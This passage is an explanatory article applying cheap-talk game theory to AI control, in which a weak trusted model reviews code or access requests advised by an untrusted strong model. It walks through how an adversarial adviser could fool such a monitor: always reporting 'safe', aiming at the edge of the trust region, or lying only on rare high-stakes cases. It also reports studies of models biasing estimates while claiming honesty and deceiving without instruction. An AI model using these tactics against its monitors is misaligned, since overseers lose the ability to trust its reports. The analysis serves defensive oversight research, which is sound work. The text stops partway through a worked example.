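# What a trusted weak model can safely learn from an untrusted strong model's advice

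## What is the problem, and how does game theory model it?

An AI developer may have a weaker model that it trusts to serve its aims and a stronger one that it does not. The stronger model detects things that the weaker one misses, so its advice could be valuable. But the advice could also be false, and the weaker model may be unable to tell. The problem is to determine how much the weaker model can learn from this advice without exposing the developer to harm.

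Economists study the same problem as advice from an informed sender to an uninformed receiver. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then determines the welfare of both. Sobel's *Giving and Receiving Advice* (2013) surveys the literature. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes using tools from this literature to work out when people can use an AI system whose aims may differ from their own. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes using a weak but trusted model to oversee a strong untrusted one as increasingly common.

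In code review, for example, the strong model writes a software change and adds the message that the change does what the developer asked and is safe. The weak model must then approve or block the change.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, collected real cases of this kind. In one, the task was to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain database query. The coding model added a check for those two values and a test. The check still lets the number 1 through, because Python treats 1 as equal to "true", so the patch fails the official test even though it looks right. Of 154 attempts by the model GPT-5.4, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of those lacked some required behaviour. When Guo and colleagues showed nine such omissions to a small reviewer model that saw only the patch, it accepted all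 nine. Nothing suggests that the coding models meant to deceive anyone, but a model with bad aims could submit the same patch with the same confident summary.

### The sender-receiver game

In game theory terms, the strong model is the sender and the weak model is the receiver. The *state* θ is what the sender knows and the receiver needs to know, which here is whether the change is harmful or sound. The sender observes θ and sends a *message* m. The receiver reads m and takes an *action* a, which here is to approve or block the change. The payoff functions u_S(a, θ) and u_R(a, θ) give the value of each action in each state to the sender and the receiver, respectively. Since the weak model works for the developer, u_R is also the developer's payoff.

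We don't need to assume that the strong model has desires in any rich sense. Bergemann and colleagues offer one reading in which an AI system's "preferences" are only shorthand for coherent behaviour.

The receiver starts with a *prior*, its probabilities for the state before any message arrives. The sender's *strategy* σ(m | θ) is the probability of each message in each state. From these two ingredients Bayes' rule yields the *posterior*, the receiver's probabilities after the message:

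P(θ | m) = P(θ) σ(m | θ) / Σ P(θ′) σ(m | θ′), with the sum running over all states θ′.

The sender's strategy appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a message's weight as evidence depends on that strategy. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of changes are harmful. Approving a sound change is worth 1 to the developer, approving a harmful one is worth −9, and blocking any change is worth 0. Without advice, the weak model should block everything, because approving everything would yield 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average.

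How the weak model should respond to a report of "safe" depends on how often the strong model gives that report for sound and for harmful changes. If the strong model reports "safe" for 95% of sound changes and only 5% of harmful ones, the posterior probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 1.3%, and the weak model should approve. If the strong model reports "safe" for every change, the posterior stays at the prior of 20%, and the weak model should keep blocking.

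The table adds a sender that reverses the truth. It compares a receiver that knows the sender's strategy with one that always assumes the mostly truthful strategy. The last two columns give average payoffs per change.

| Sender's strategy | Probability of harm after "safe" | Receiver knows the strategy | Receiver assumes "mostly truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly truthful | 1.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
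| Always "safe" | 20% | 0 | −1.0 |
| "Safe" only when harmful | 100% | 0.80 | −1.8 |

In the table, the adviser that always lies does the most damage to a receiver that believes it, but it is the most useful adviser to a receiver that knows it always lies and infers the opposite of each message.

### Where the sender's strategy comes from

Game theorists derive the sender's strategy from its incentives by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Wolitzky (2024) lists three conditions in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes. The sender sends only messages that serve it best, given how the receiver reacts. The receiver takes the best action given its posterior. The posterior follows from Bayes' rule for every message the sender actually uses.

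There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The sender has no reason to tie its messages to the state if the receiver ignores them all, and the receiver is right to ignore messages that are unrelated to the state.

Whether a better equilibrium exists depends on the payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that wants to put an able applicant in a demanding job and a less able one in an easier job. If the applicant would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, she will always claim high ability, and her claim conveys nothing. Likewise, a strong model that gains from approval whatever the quality of its code will report "safe" every time, which is the middle row of the table.

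Farrell and Rabin consider babbling an absurd prediction when the two sides share a language and an interest. People start from the literal meaning of a statement and then consider why the speaker would want them to believe it. Communication would work just as well, though, if both sides understood "my ability is low" to mean the opposite. But if the liar means harm and the receiver starts to take its messages to mean the opposite, the liar does better by changing them, so the bottom row of the table cannot last as an equilibrium between enemies.

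Language models do not necessarily play equilibrium strategies. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senders. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and had a payoff that favoured a receiver's guess somewhat above that number. On a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full revelation, the most informative equilibria score between 0.18 and 0.53, depending on the size of the sender's bias. Excluding one model that often broke the required format, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96. They mostly announced the true number plus their own bias. A receiver that knows this can subtract the bias and recover the truth, while one that takes the announcements literally is wrong by the same amount each time. The result is encouraging about the honesty of those models under those prompts, but it also means that a developer cannot infer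 a model's strategy from its incentives alone.

### Why advice that one may ignore cannot hurt, and when it does

A receiver that understands the sender's strategy never loses, on average, by hearing a message. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents the short proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Put in terms of advice, it compares two quantities:

- deciding without the message: max over a of Σ_m Σ_θ P(θ) σ(m | θ) u_R(a, θ)
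- deciding after the message: Σ_m [max over a of Σ_θ P(θ) σ(m | θ) u_R(a, θ)]

The two lines differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over messages. The receiver must choose one action for all cases if it gets no message, but it can choose a separate action for each message if it does. Because it can still choose the same action every time, getting the message cannot lower its best attainable average. That average rises whenever some message that could arrive would make another action strictly better than the one it would choose without a message.

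The proof rests on conditions that Skyrms makes explicit, and advice from an untrusted model can break them.

Getting the information must not change the state. Skyrms gives the counterexample of a man in a comic film who must keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The receiver must also update correctly and expect to do so. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him draw the opposite conclusion from whatever he observes. A message that worked on the weak model as an instruction rather than as evidence would have a similar effect.

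The proof also holds the sender's strategy fixed, but a strategic sender may adjust to what the receiver knows. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, constructs games in which learning facts before the conversation makes the receiver worse off. In one of them, once a certain probability in the receiver's prior passes 13/36, the receiver considers two of the possible sender types so unlikely that every remaining equilibrium leaves it no better off than if the sender had said nothing. So although a message cannot hurt a receiver that understands it, learning facts beforehand can, because the sender may then no longer say anything useful.

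The most likely failure is that the receiver misjudges the sender's strategy. In the table, this mistake lowers a payoff of 0 to −1, and one of 0.80 to −1.8. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) defines *credulity* as excessive trust in messages by a receiver that is aware of the sender's incentives. The opposite error, overcautiousness, wastes good advice, but even a receiver that ignores all advice loses only the information it contained.

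Language models tend to accept too much advice in at least one relevant task. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot plausible but invalid comments on code. About 64% of the comments were valid, yet every model accepted more than 85% of them, so each must have accepted at least about three in five of the invalid ones. People can make the same mistake. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer on every internal code change, and they warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

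### Three kinds of adviser

How far the receiver can know the sender's strategy depends on what it knows about the sender's aims.

An adviser with a *known bias* wants an action that is a fixed distance from the one the receiver wants. Let θ now be the level of access to a computer system that a piece of code ought to have, from 0 to 1, and let a be the level that the weak model grants. The usual payoffs are u_R = −(a − θ)² for the developer and u_S = −(a − θ − b)² for the strong model. The developer therefore wants a = θ, the strong model wants a = θ + b, and both know b. Crawford and Sobel showed that such an adviser can still convey some information about θ, but only by indicating a range in which it lies.

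When an adviser has *unknown alignment*, the receiver does not know whether the adviser shares its interests. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that the adviser reports truthfully with a known probability α and otherwise may send any message. The receiver plans for the most harmful messages an untruthful adviser could send. The resulting rule accepts moderate reports as stated and treats extreme reports as less extreme.

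An *outright adversary* (α = 0) has a payoff that is the exact negative of the receiver's. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium is then worth the same as babbling. The receiver can ignore the adviser, so it never gets less than its payoff without advice, and the adversary can babble, so the receiver never gets more. This result requires exactly opposed payoffs. If the two sides rank the actions in opposite orders but care about them with different intensity, they may still be able to communicate useful information.

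Unknown alignment seems the most realistic case for a strong AI model, since developers rarely know that a model is hostile or how far its aims differ from theirs. The other two cases are easier to analyse, and they show how well or badly a receiver might do.

### Talk, evidence and delegation

The payoffs do not settle everything. It also matters what the messages are made of, and which side can bind itself beforehand.

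*Cheap talk* consists of messages, such as "This change is safe", that bind nobody, cannot be verified and have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin stress that it can still affect payoffs greatly once somebody acts on it. In a cheap-talk game neither side has *commitment*, the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it. The sender says whatever serves it best after seeing the state, and the receiver does whatever looks best after reading the message.

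If the sender could commit to a policy for its messages, and the receiver knew that policy, the game would be one of *persuasion*. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the better model for AI advisers, because they communicate after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. A finished model's weights do fix its policy, but this doesn't count as commitment here, because the receiver would have to know the policy and nobody can yet read it off the weights.

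*Verifiable evidence* differs from talk because the messages available to the sender depend on the state. A strong model can write "all tests pass" about any change, but it cannot make an honest test run succeed on code that fails the test. It can still withhold the result of a failed test.

Guo and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between testimony, which is the coding model's own text, and evidence, which the reviewing side has checked by running something. When the reviewer, GPT-4.1, received well-organised but unchecked material, it caught 91% of the defective patches in a set of 32 cases but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. When it received the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 cases in a separate set correctly. Reviewers do not ordinarily have those tests, so the latter result is an upper bound.

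Under *delegation*, the receiver lets the adviser choose the action, usually from a restricted set, instead of judging the adviser's messages. For example, the developer might let the strong model merge its own changes to the documentation but not to the login system. The receiver must commit to not overruling a permitted choice. Wolitzky points out that delegation makes more outcomes attainable than cheap talk does, because the action no longer has to be the one the receiver considers best after every message.

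### What "safely" means

The weak model rarely knows the strong model's strategy, so it cannot rely on Good's theorem. It can still ask what a given way of using the advice would bring if the adviser turned out as badly as it might. Dworczak and Smolin define the guaranteed payoff of a decision rule as

α × (payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest payoff that an untruthful adviser could cause).

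A rule for using advice is *safe* here if its guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from ignoring the adviser. Ignoring the adviser is itself safe, so the best rule can never do worse than that. The interesting cases are those where it does strictly better.

Under the rule "approve whenever the strong model reports that the change is safe" and the payoffs used above, a truthful and error-free adviser would give the developer a payoff of 0.8 per change. The worst adviser, which recommends only the harmful changes, would give −1.8. At α = 0.9 the guaranteed payoff is 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54, which is more than the 0 from blocking everything, so the rule is safe. At α = 0.6 the guaranteed payoff is only 0.48 − 0.72 = −0.24, so the weak model would do better to ignore the advice.

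Safety in this sense concerns averages. Even at α = 0.9, an adversarial adviser could get harmful changes approved in up to 2% of all cases, and the rule counts as safe only because the gains from sound changes outweigh that loss. Whether it is safe therefore also depends on how much damage a harmful change does. If each one caused a loss of 90 instead of 9, the same rule and α would give a guaranteed payoff of −1.08.

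## How much can an adviser with a known bias convey?

If the weak model knows exactly what the strong model wants, how much it can learn depends on how far their aims differ and how many actions the weak model can take. With only two actions, approve and block, it may learn nothing useful.

### Yes-or-no decisions

In the code-review example, 20% of changes are harmful, and without advice the weak model blocks every change. If p is the probability of harm, approval is worth (1 − p) − 9p on average, so the weak model should approve only if p is below 10%. Now let the strong model gain from approval regardless of the quality of its code. Its messages are then useless in every equilibrium:

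1. If one message led to approval more often than another, the strong model would never send the other one, whether the change was sound or harmful. All the messages it does send must therefore lead to approval equally often.
2. The posteriors average out to the prior of 20%. So after at least one message the probability of harm is 20% or more, and the weak model blocks the change.
3. Since all messages lead to approval equally often, the weak model blocks after every one of them. It earns 0, as it would without advice.

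The messages can still carry some information. For instance, one could lower p from 20% to 15%. But none can lower it below 10%, so none changes the decision. As explained earlier, advice from an outright adversary is equally worthless.

The impossibility disappears if the adviser would also rather see the worst changes blocked. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, analyse a professor who recommends students to an employer, and their model fits code review equally well. Suppose a change's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the developer wants a change approved if its expected quality is above 0.6. The strong model wants approval for everything above a lower threshold x. If it recommends exactly those changes, their average quality is (1 + x)/2, which is more than 0.6 as long as x is above 0.2. With x = 0.3, the weak model does best by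 following the recommendations, even though it then approves 70% of changes when only 40% meet the developer's standard. If x is below 0.2, the recommended changes are too poor on average, and the weak model blocks everything again. Checking some of the claims also removes the impossibility, because a false "safe" can then fail the check.

### Matters of degree

An adviser can convey more when the action is a matter of degree. In the earlier example, the weak model grants a piece of code a level of access a, and the right level is θ. The developer's loss is again (a − θ)², and the strong model's is (a − θ − b)², which is smallest when a = θ + b. All values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

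The strong model cannot credibly report the exact level. If the weak model believed its numbers, the strong model would report θ + b instead of θ. If the weak model subtracted b, the strong model would add 2b, and so on. But Crawford and Sobel showed that the strong model can credibly report a range. If it can only name ranges, it cannot exaggerate slightly and has to claim the next range, which may bring it more access than it wants.

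We can find ranges that work by dividing the scale into N *cells* with boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂, …, t_N = 1. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give the full derivation, which has three steps.

- When the weak model hears that θ lies in cell j, its best action is the middle of the cell: a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2.
- If θ lies exactly on the boundary t_j, the strong model must be indifferent between a_j and a_{j+1}. If it strictly preferred one of them, it would also prefer that one for levels just across the boundary, and it would misreport those. Its ideal action must therefore lie halfway between the two: t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1})/2.
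- Putting the midpoints into this equation gives t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b. Each cell is longer by 4b than the one below it.

The cell lengths must add up to 1, so if the first cell has length ℓ, then Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N cells are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

For b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two cells and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. The first cell runs from 0 to 0.3 and the second from 0.3 to 1. The weak model grants 0.15 after the message "low" and 0.65 after the message "high". If the strong model sees θ = 0.3, its ideal grant is 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65.

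The boundary between "low" and "high" has to be below the middle of the scale. If it were at 0.5, the actions would be 0.25 and 0.75. At θ = 0.45, the strong model's preferred action would be 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "high". Moving the boundary down to 0.3 removes this incentive. As a result, a message in the direction of the adviser's bias is vaguer than one against it. "Low" narrows the level to a range of 0.3, but "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7.

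The average squared error within a cell of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and the cell occurs with probability ℓ. The developer's average loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling, the weak model always grants 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The adviser's two possible messages therefore cut the average loss by more than 60%.

| Bias b | Most cells possible | Boundaries between cells | Developer's average loss |
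|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

When the bias b is small, the loss is about b/3. At b = 0.25 the adviser can convey nothing, even though the two sides still agree that riskier cases call for less access.

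The strong model's lack of credibility increases its own loss. Its average loss is always the developer's loss plus b², or about 0.041 when b = 0.1. If it could commit to telling the truth, it would lose only b² = 0.01. If the developer let the strong model set the level itself, the developer would also lose only 0.01, so delegation is a serious alternative to advice when the bias is small.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, for a wide class of payoffs, every equilibrium divides the scale into ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

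### More than one equilibrium

There is an equilibrium for every number of cells from one (babbling) up to the maximum. With b = 0.01, the two models could settle on any of seven equilibria, and the developer's loss would range from 0.003 with seven cells to 0.083 with one.

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most cells before the adviser sees the state. After seeing it, the adviser may prefer one with fewer cells. For example, with b = 0.1 and θ = 0.4, the strong model's ideal outcome is 0.5. Babbling would produce that outcome, but the equilibrium with two cells produces 0.65.

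The uniform scale and squared losses also make the problem unusually easy to solve. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, studied games with any finite set of states and actions and any payoffs. Finding a babbling equilibrium in these games is trivial. But deciding whether any equilibrium is better for the receiver than babbling is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems believed to be hard. Even finding an equilibrium that is close to the best one for the sender is NP-hard.

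One of their examples shows how intricate a good equilibrium can be. There are two equally likely states and four actions. The adviser sends one of two messages, each of which is right three times out of four. After each message, the receiver tosses a coin to choose between two particular actions. The coin tosses make the adviser indifferent between its messages, so it is willing to send the right one more often. The receiver gets 1 on average, compared with 0 under babbling. If it always chose the same one of the two actions instead, the adviser would have a reason to change its messages.

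These are worst-case results. Babichenko and colleagues give fast methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium when there are only two actions, as in plain code review, or when the number of states is fixed. For richer decisions, though, a weak model probably could not work out from the payoffs alone what the strong model's messages should mean, and would have to learn their meaning from examples.

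### Why a ranking can be credible

If a strong model always favors approval, its praise for a single change isn't credible, but it may still be able to convey which of two changes is better.

Suppose the strong model submits two changes whose qualities are independent, and the developer again wants a change approved only if its expected quality is above 0.6. Without advice, each change has an expected quality of 0.5, so the weak model blocks both. If the strong model ranks them truthfully, the expected quality is 2/3 for the better change and 1/3 for the worse one, so the weak model approves the better one. The strong model cannot get both approved, whatever it says. It can only choose which one, so it will rank them correctly if it gains even slightly more from the approval of a good change than from that of a bad one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh call this *comparative cheap talk*. The strong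 model can't exaggerate the quality of both changes because it can only praise one at the expense of the other.

The same idea works for levels of access. Let two pieces of code need levels θ₁ and θ₂, with θ₁ the higher, and let the weak model grant a high level H to the one ranked first and a low level L to the other. Compared with the reversed ranking, the truthful one improves the strong model's total payoff by

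2(θ₁ − θ₂)(H − L).

The bias b cancels out of this expression. The strong model is biased toward more access for both pieces of code, but it does better when the higher level goes to the one that needs more. Its ranking of the two is therefore credible however large the bias is, provided the bias is the same for both. When b = 0.3, for example, the strong model can convey nothing about a single piece of code, but ranking two reduces the developer's loss on each from 0.083 to 0.056.

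Longer rankings convey more. For N independent items, the loss per item is 1/(6(N + 1)). With b = 0.1, ranking five items already gives a lower loss per item (0.028) than sending a separate "low" or "high" message about each (0.031). As the list grows, an item's rank shows almost exactly where it lies on the scale, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that average payoffs approach those under full information.

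The developer should ask for a complete ranking, because the strong model may prefer to give less information. With three changes, a complete ranking gives expected qualities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the weak model approves only the first. If the strong model names only the best two, without ranking them, each has an expected quality of 5/8, and the weak model approves both. In a very long list, grouping changes this way could get 80% of them approved when only 40% are good enough.

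There are several ways in which a ranking can fail:

- *Sabotage.* The argument needs both sides to want the better item to come first. A model that gains most from the approval of its most harmful change would put that one at the top.
- *Favourites.* If the strong model cares much more about one item than about the others, the weak model has reason to doubt its place in the ranking. With squared losses, a comparison of two items survives moderate differences in bias if the weak model discounts the favourite. Larger differences leave less information in the ranking or destroy it.
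- *Shared flaws.* A ranking conveys only how the items differ. If every change relies on the same insecure library, even a perfectly honest ranking will not reveal it.
- *Private information.* Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that a professor may push a weak candidate if the strong one will do well in the interview anyway. Likewise, if the weak model runs its own tests, the strong model might rank a doubtful change first and rely on the tests to get the sound one through.

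*Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, a companion paper by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, shows that even an expert who wants the same thing in every state can always make some credible comparison between several dimensions. A well-balanced comparison is credible because the expert has no reason to distort it.

### What language models do with a stated bias

The benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues directly tests the Crawford-Sobel prediction. The researchers logged 39,569 messages from their eight models. Some prompts only stated the rules, others told the model to maximise its own payoff, and others stressed accurate and honest communication.

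They used *normalised mutual information* to measure how much the messages conveyed. They divided the states into 20 equal bins and calculated how much a message reduced uncertainty about which bin the state was in. The observed figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.

| Bias | Cells in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information observed |
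|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still far more than any equilibrium allows. They announced the state θ plus their bias b almost exactly, instead of naming ranges. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports lay within 0.002 of θ + b. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference, so the models evidently added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

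To test whether the models were simply unable to work out the equilibrium, the researchers told them the number of cells as a hint and counted how many messages named a correct cell. Gemini 3.5 Flash named one in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, depending on the bias. Two other reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without such reasoning almost never did.

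A model might produce the right cells by calculation or by recalling a textbook formula. In another condition, the hint overstated the number of cells by two, and no equilibrium exists with that many. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named a cell of the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 often replied with a bare label such as "Interval 9", so it may have succeeded with the correct hint more by following it than by calculating.

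At least some of the models could therefore play the equilibrium but were not inclined to do so without a hint. One should not read too much into this, because vagueness would not have helped the sender. The researchers fitted the benchmark's receiver, a statistical procedure, to each model's messages, and it automatically subtracted any constant exaggeration. Against such a receiver, the sender's loss under full revelation is b², or 0.014 when b = 0.12, compared with 0.050 for the equilibrium messages. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues likewise conclude that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness helps the sender.

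A weak model could also lose good advice by misreading its format, as the experiment's original procedure did. That procedure read the first number in each message, so it took "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. It therefore gave GPT-5.5 an information score of 0.17 in a condition where 80% of the model's messages stated the exact equilibrium ranges. After the researchers corrected the procedure, the score was 0.54.

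### Why an adviser might reveal more than the equilibrium

One possible explanation is that the models expected the receiver to take every number at face value. In that case the sender's best message is exactly θ + b, because the receiver will then choose the action the sender wants. The models' reports matched θ + b exactly for every bias tested. If this explanation is right, the models tried to exploit the receiver and failed only because the receiver was better informed than they assumed.

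Another explanation is that lying has a cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to the Crawford-Sobel game. The cost might come from audits and penalties, the effort of falsifying data, or an aversion to lying. Training that punishes false statements could plausibly have a similar effect on a language model.

In Kartik's main example, an adviser that sees θ and claims r pays k(r − θ)², where k is the intensity of the cost. Suppose that the receiver can work out the state from the claim. If the adviser makes the receiver believe in a state that is higher by a small amount dθ, it gains 2b·dθ. To do this it must raise its claim by some amount dr, which costs it 2k(r − θ)·dr. In equilibrium the two must balance, so

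dr/dθ = b / (k(r − θ)).

The lowest type of adviser tells the truth. For higher types, the exaggeration r − θ grows with θ and levels off as it approaches b/k. The receiver expects this exaggeration and subtracts it. A higher type that told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would discount its claim too.

The scale ends at 1, however, which limits how far the adviser can exaggerate, so it makes the same top claim for all the highest states. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the formulas imply that the adviser reveals every state below about 0.86 and pools the rest. The developer's average loss is then about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 when lying carries no penalty. A penalty for lying also helps where advice would otherwise convey nothing. In this example, the adviser conveys some information as long as b is less than k + 1/4.

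The models' behaviour resembles this equilibrium with k = 1, where the exaggeration is close to b over most of the scale. But Kartik's adviser exaggerates very little in the lowest states, whereas the models added the same amount throughout. The receiver's credulity explains this constant exaggeration better. Kartik treats credulity as a special case of his model. If the receiver is credulous with probability q, the sender behaves as if it had a lying cost of intensity q/(1 − q), which is lowest when it claims θ + b. In experiments, people also often reveal more than the equilibrium without lying costs predicts, which Kartik considers consistent with such costs.

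It matters which kind of falsehood is penalized. In Kartik's equilibrium, most claims are literally false but do not mislead the receiver about states in the revealing range. *Truth and Deception* (2026) separates the penalty for departing from the literal truth from the penalty for creating a false belief, and assumes that the available language describes the state imperfectly. A heavier penalty for literal falsehood then reduces the sender's bias but also makes the sender pass on more of the language's errors. A model trained to say only literally correct things could similarly mislead its reader.

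A third explanation is that the adviser is still learning. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the rational sender with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, which repeats messages that have earned it a high payoff. The receiver knows the algorithm's current policy and always responds optimally. The paper proves that when the sender has a bias, learning never settles and the Crawford-Sobel equilibria are unstable. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm uses one message for all states above a threshold and reveals the states below it almost fully. It keeps shifting toward reporting each of these lower states as the next higher one, and the receiver keeps adjusting. Both sides do better than in the best equilibrium.

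Calvano and colleagues assume that the receiver learns the sender's policy faster than the policy changes, so this result is good news for a developer only if the weak model can do the same. If the weak model relied on outdated meanings, it would err by however much the meanings had shifted since. The algorithm studied is also far simpler than a language model, so the result shows what reward-driven learning can do but doesn't predict what will happen in practice.

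### From stated bias to hidden aims

A weak model can subtract a known, constant exaggeration, and even a small unknown one does little harm. If the weak model knows only that b lies between 0 and 0.12, it can subtract 0.06 from each report and never be wrong by more than 0.06. Its average loss would be at most 0.0036, a tenth of the equilibrium loss for b = 0.12.

But this relies on the strong model adding the same amount every time. The models in the benchmark were given their bias in the prompt, as part of a game, and the researchers knew it too. A model's own aims might not produce a constant offset.

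*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' own values affect their answers. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions that a bet on the answer will send money to a good or a bad cause. The researchers compared the estimates when a high answer helped the good cause with those when a low answer did. Most models shifted their estimates to some degree. In one run, where an answer below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised its estimate step by step to 36 million, while repeatedly asserting that it was giving its honest view.

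A weak model that received only the figure of 36 million could not correct for the bias, because it would not know that the strong model cared about the outcome, or in which direction. Some of the tested models, such as those in the Qwen family, explained in their reasoning how the cause influenced them, but others denied any influence. The same study also found a bias in a task closer to code review. Coding agents graded text answers that all came from one model, and gave higher marks to those labelled as the work of more capable models. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases were small and that the study did not test real high-stakes decisions.

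Two further experiments suggest that models also mislead others without being told to, and that they adapt their methods to the rules. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents representing different users worked on a shared task in which honesty could conflict with confidentiality and with their users' interests. All nine models tested showed uninstructed behaviour, including deception, although the researchers do not claim that the rates would carry over to other settings. *Verification Required* (2026) had language models try to persuade a receiver under different rules about how credible their claims had to be. Under a disclosure rule, which is much closer to a setting in which vagueness helps the adviser, the models largely stopped inventing facts but left out unfavourable ones instead.

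Averages over many messages are also a poor guide to a model with hidden aims. Such a model could report the exact truth in thousands of routine cases and raise its number only for the few pieces of code whose access it aims to expand. It would score close to 1 on the benchmark's scale. A correction fitted to its routine reports would subtract nothing, and the weak model would accept the few false reports in full.

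## When is advice worth using if the adviser may be an adversary?

A weak model cannot correct for a strong model's bias without information about the strong model's objective. It can still use the advice in a way that helps on average, even if the strong model turns out to be adversarial. How much advice it can use depends on α, the probability that the strong model is truthful, and on how much harm a mistake would do.

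Dworczak and Smolin derive the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff, assuming that an untruthful adviser does as much damage as it can.

The receiver plans for the worst because it cannot rule out any particular output, not because it expects sabotage. If a misaligned model merely flatters or exaggerates, the developer does better than the guaranteed payoff.

A truthful adviser reports its honest belief about the state. That belief can be uncertain but must be calibrated, which means that of the changes the adviser rates as 30% likely to be harmful, 30% are. A model that confidently submits broken patches is therefore not truthful in this sense, even if it has no harmful intent.

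### The trust region

Suppose the strong model reports a probability that a code change is harmful. If the weak model adopts every report as its own estimate, an adversarial strong model can report 0 when its own estimate is close to 1, and the weak model will treat the change as certainly safe. The more sharply the weak model reacts to extreme reports, the more it can lose.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to a *trust-region* rule. Under such a rule, the weak model fixes a set of beliefs, the trust region. It takes any report inside the region at face value, combines it with its own evidence by Bayes' rule and chooses the best action. If a report lies outside the region, the weak model replaces it with the closest belief inside.

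"Closest" has a precise meaning here. Let U(m) be the best average payoff the weak model can get if its belief is m. If the true belief is m but the weak model acts on m′, it loses

D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − ∇U(m′)·(m − m′),

where ∇U is the slope of U. Mathematicians call this quantity a Bregman distance. The weak model replaces an outside report m with the m′ in the region that makes this loss smallest. An adversary faces the same set of options and wants the loss to be as large as possible, so it always steers the weak model to the edge of the region that lies farthest from its own true belief. It has no use for reports in the interior. The weak model can take those at face value because only a truthful adviser sends them.

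With a wider region, the weak model gains more if the adviser is truthful and loses more if it is an adversary. When there are two states, such as "harmful" and "sound", the region is an interval that contains the prior, and its width depends on α.

### A worked example

Suppose a change is equally likely to be harmful or sound, and the weak model must choose a number a between 0 and 1. It loses (1 − a)² if the change is harmful and a² if it is sound. If the true probability of harm is μ, the best choice is a = μ, and any other choice adds (a − μ)² to the average loss. Suppose the strong model's honest belief μ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the trust region runs from 1 − h to h for some upper limit h.

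Dworczak and Smolin's conditions determine h in three steps:

1. An adversary whose true belief is below 1/2 does the most damage by making the weak model act on h. If its belief is above 1/2, it aims for 1 − h.
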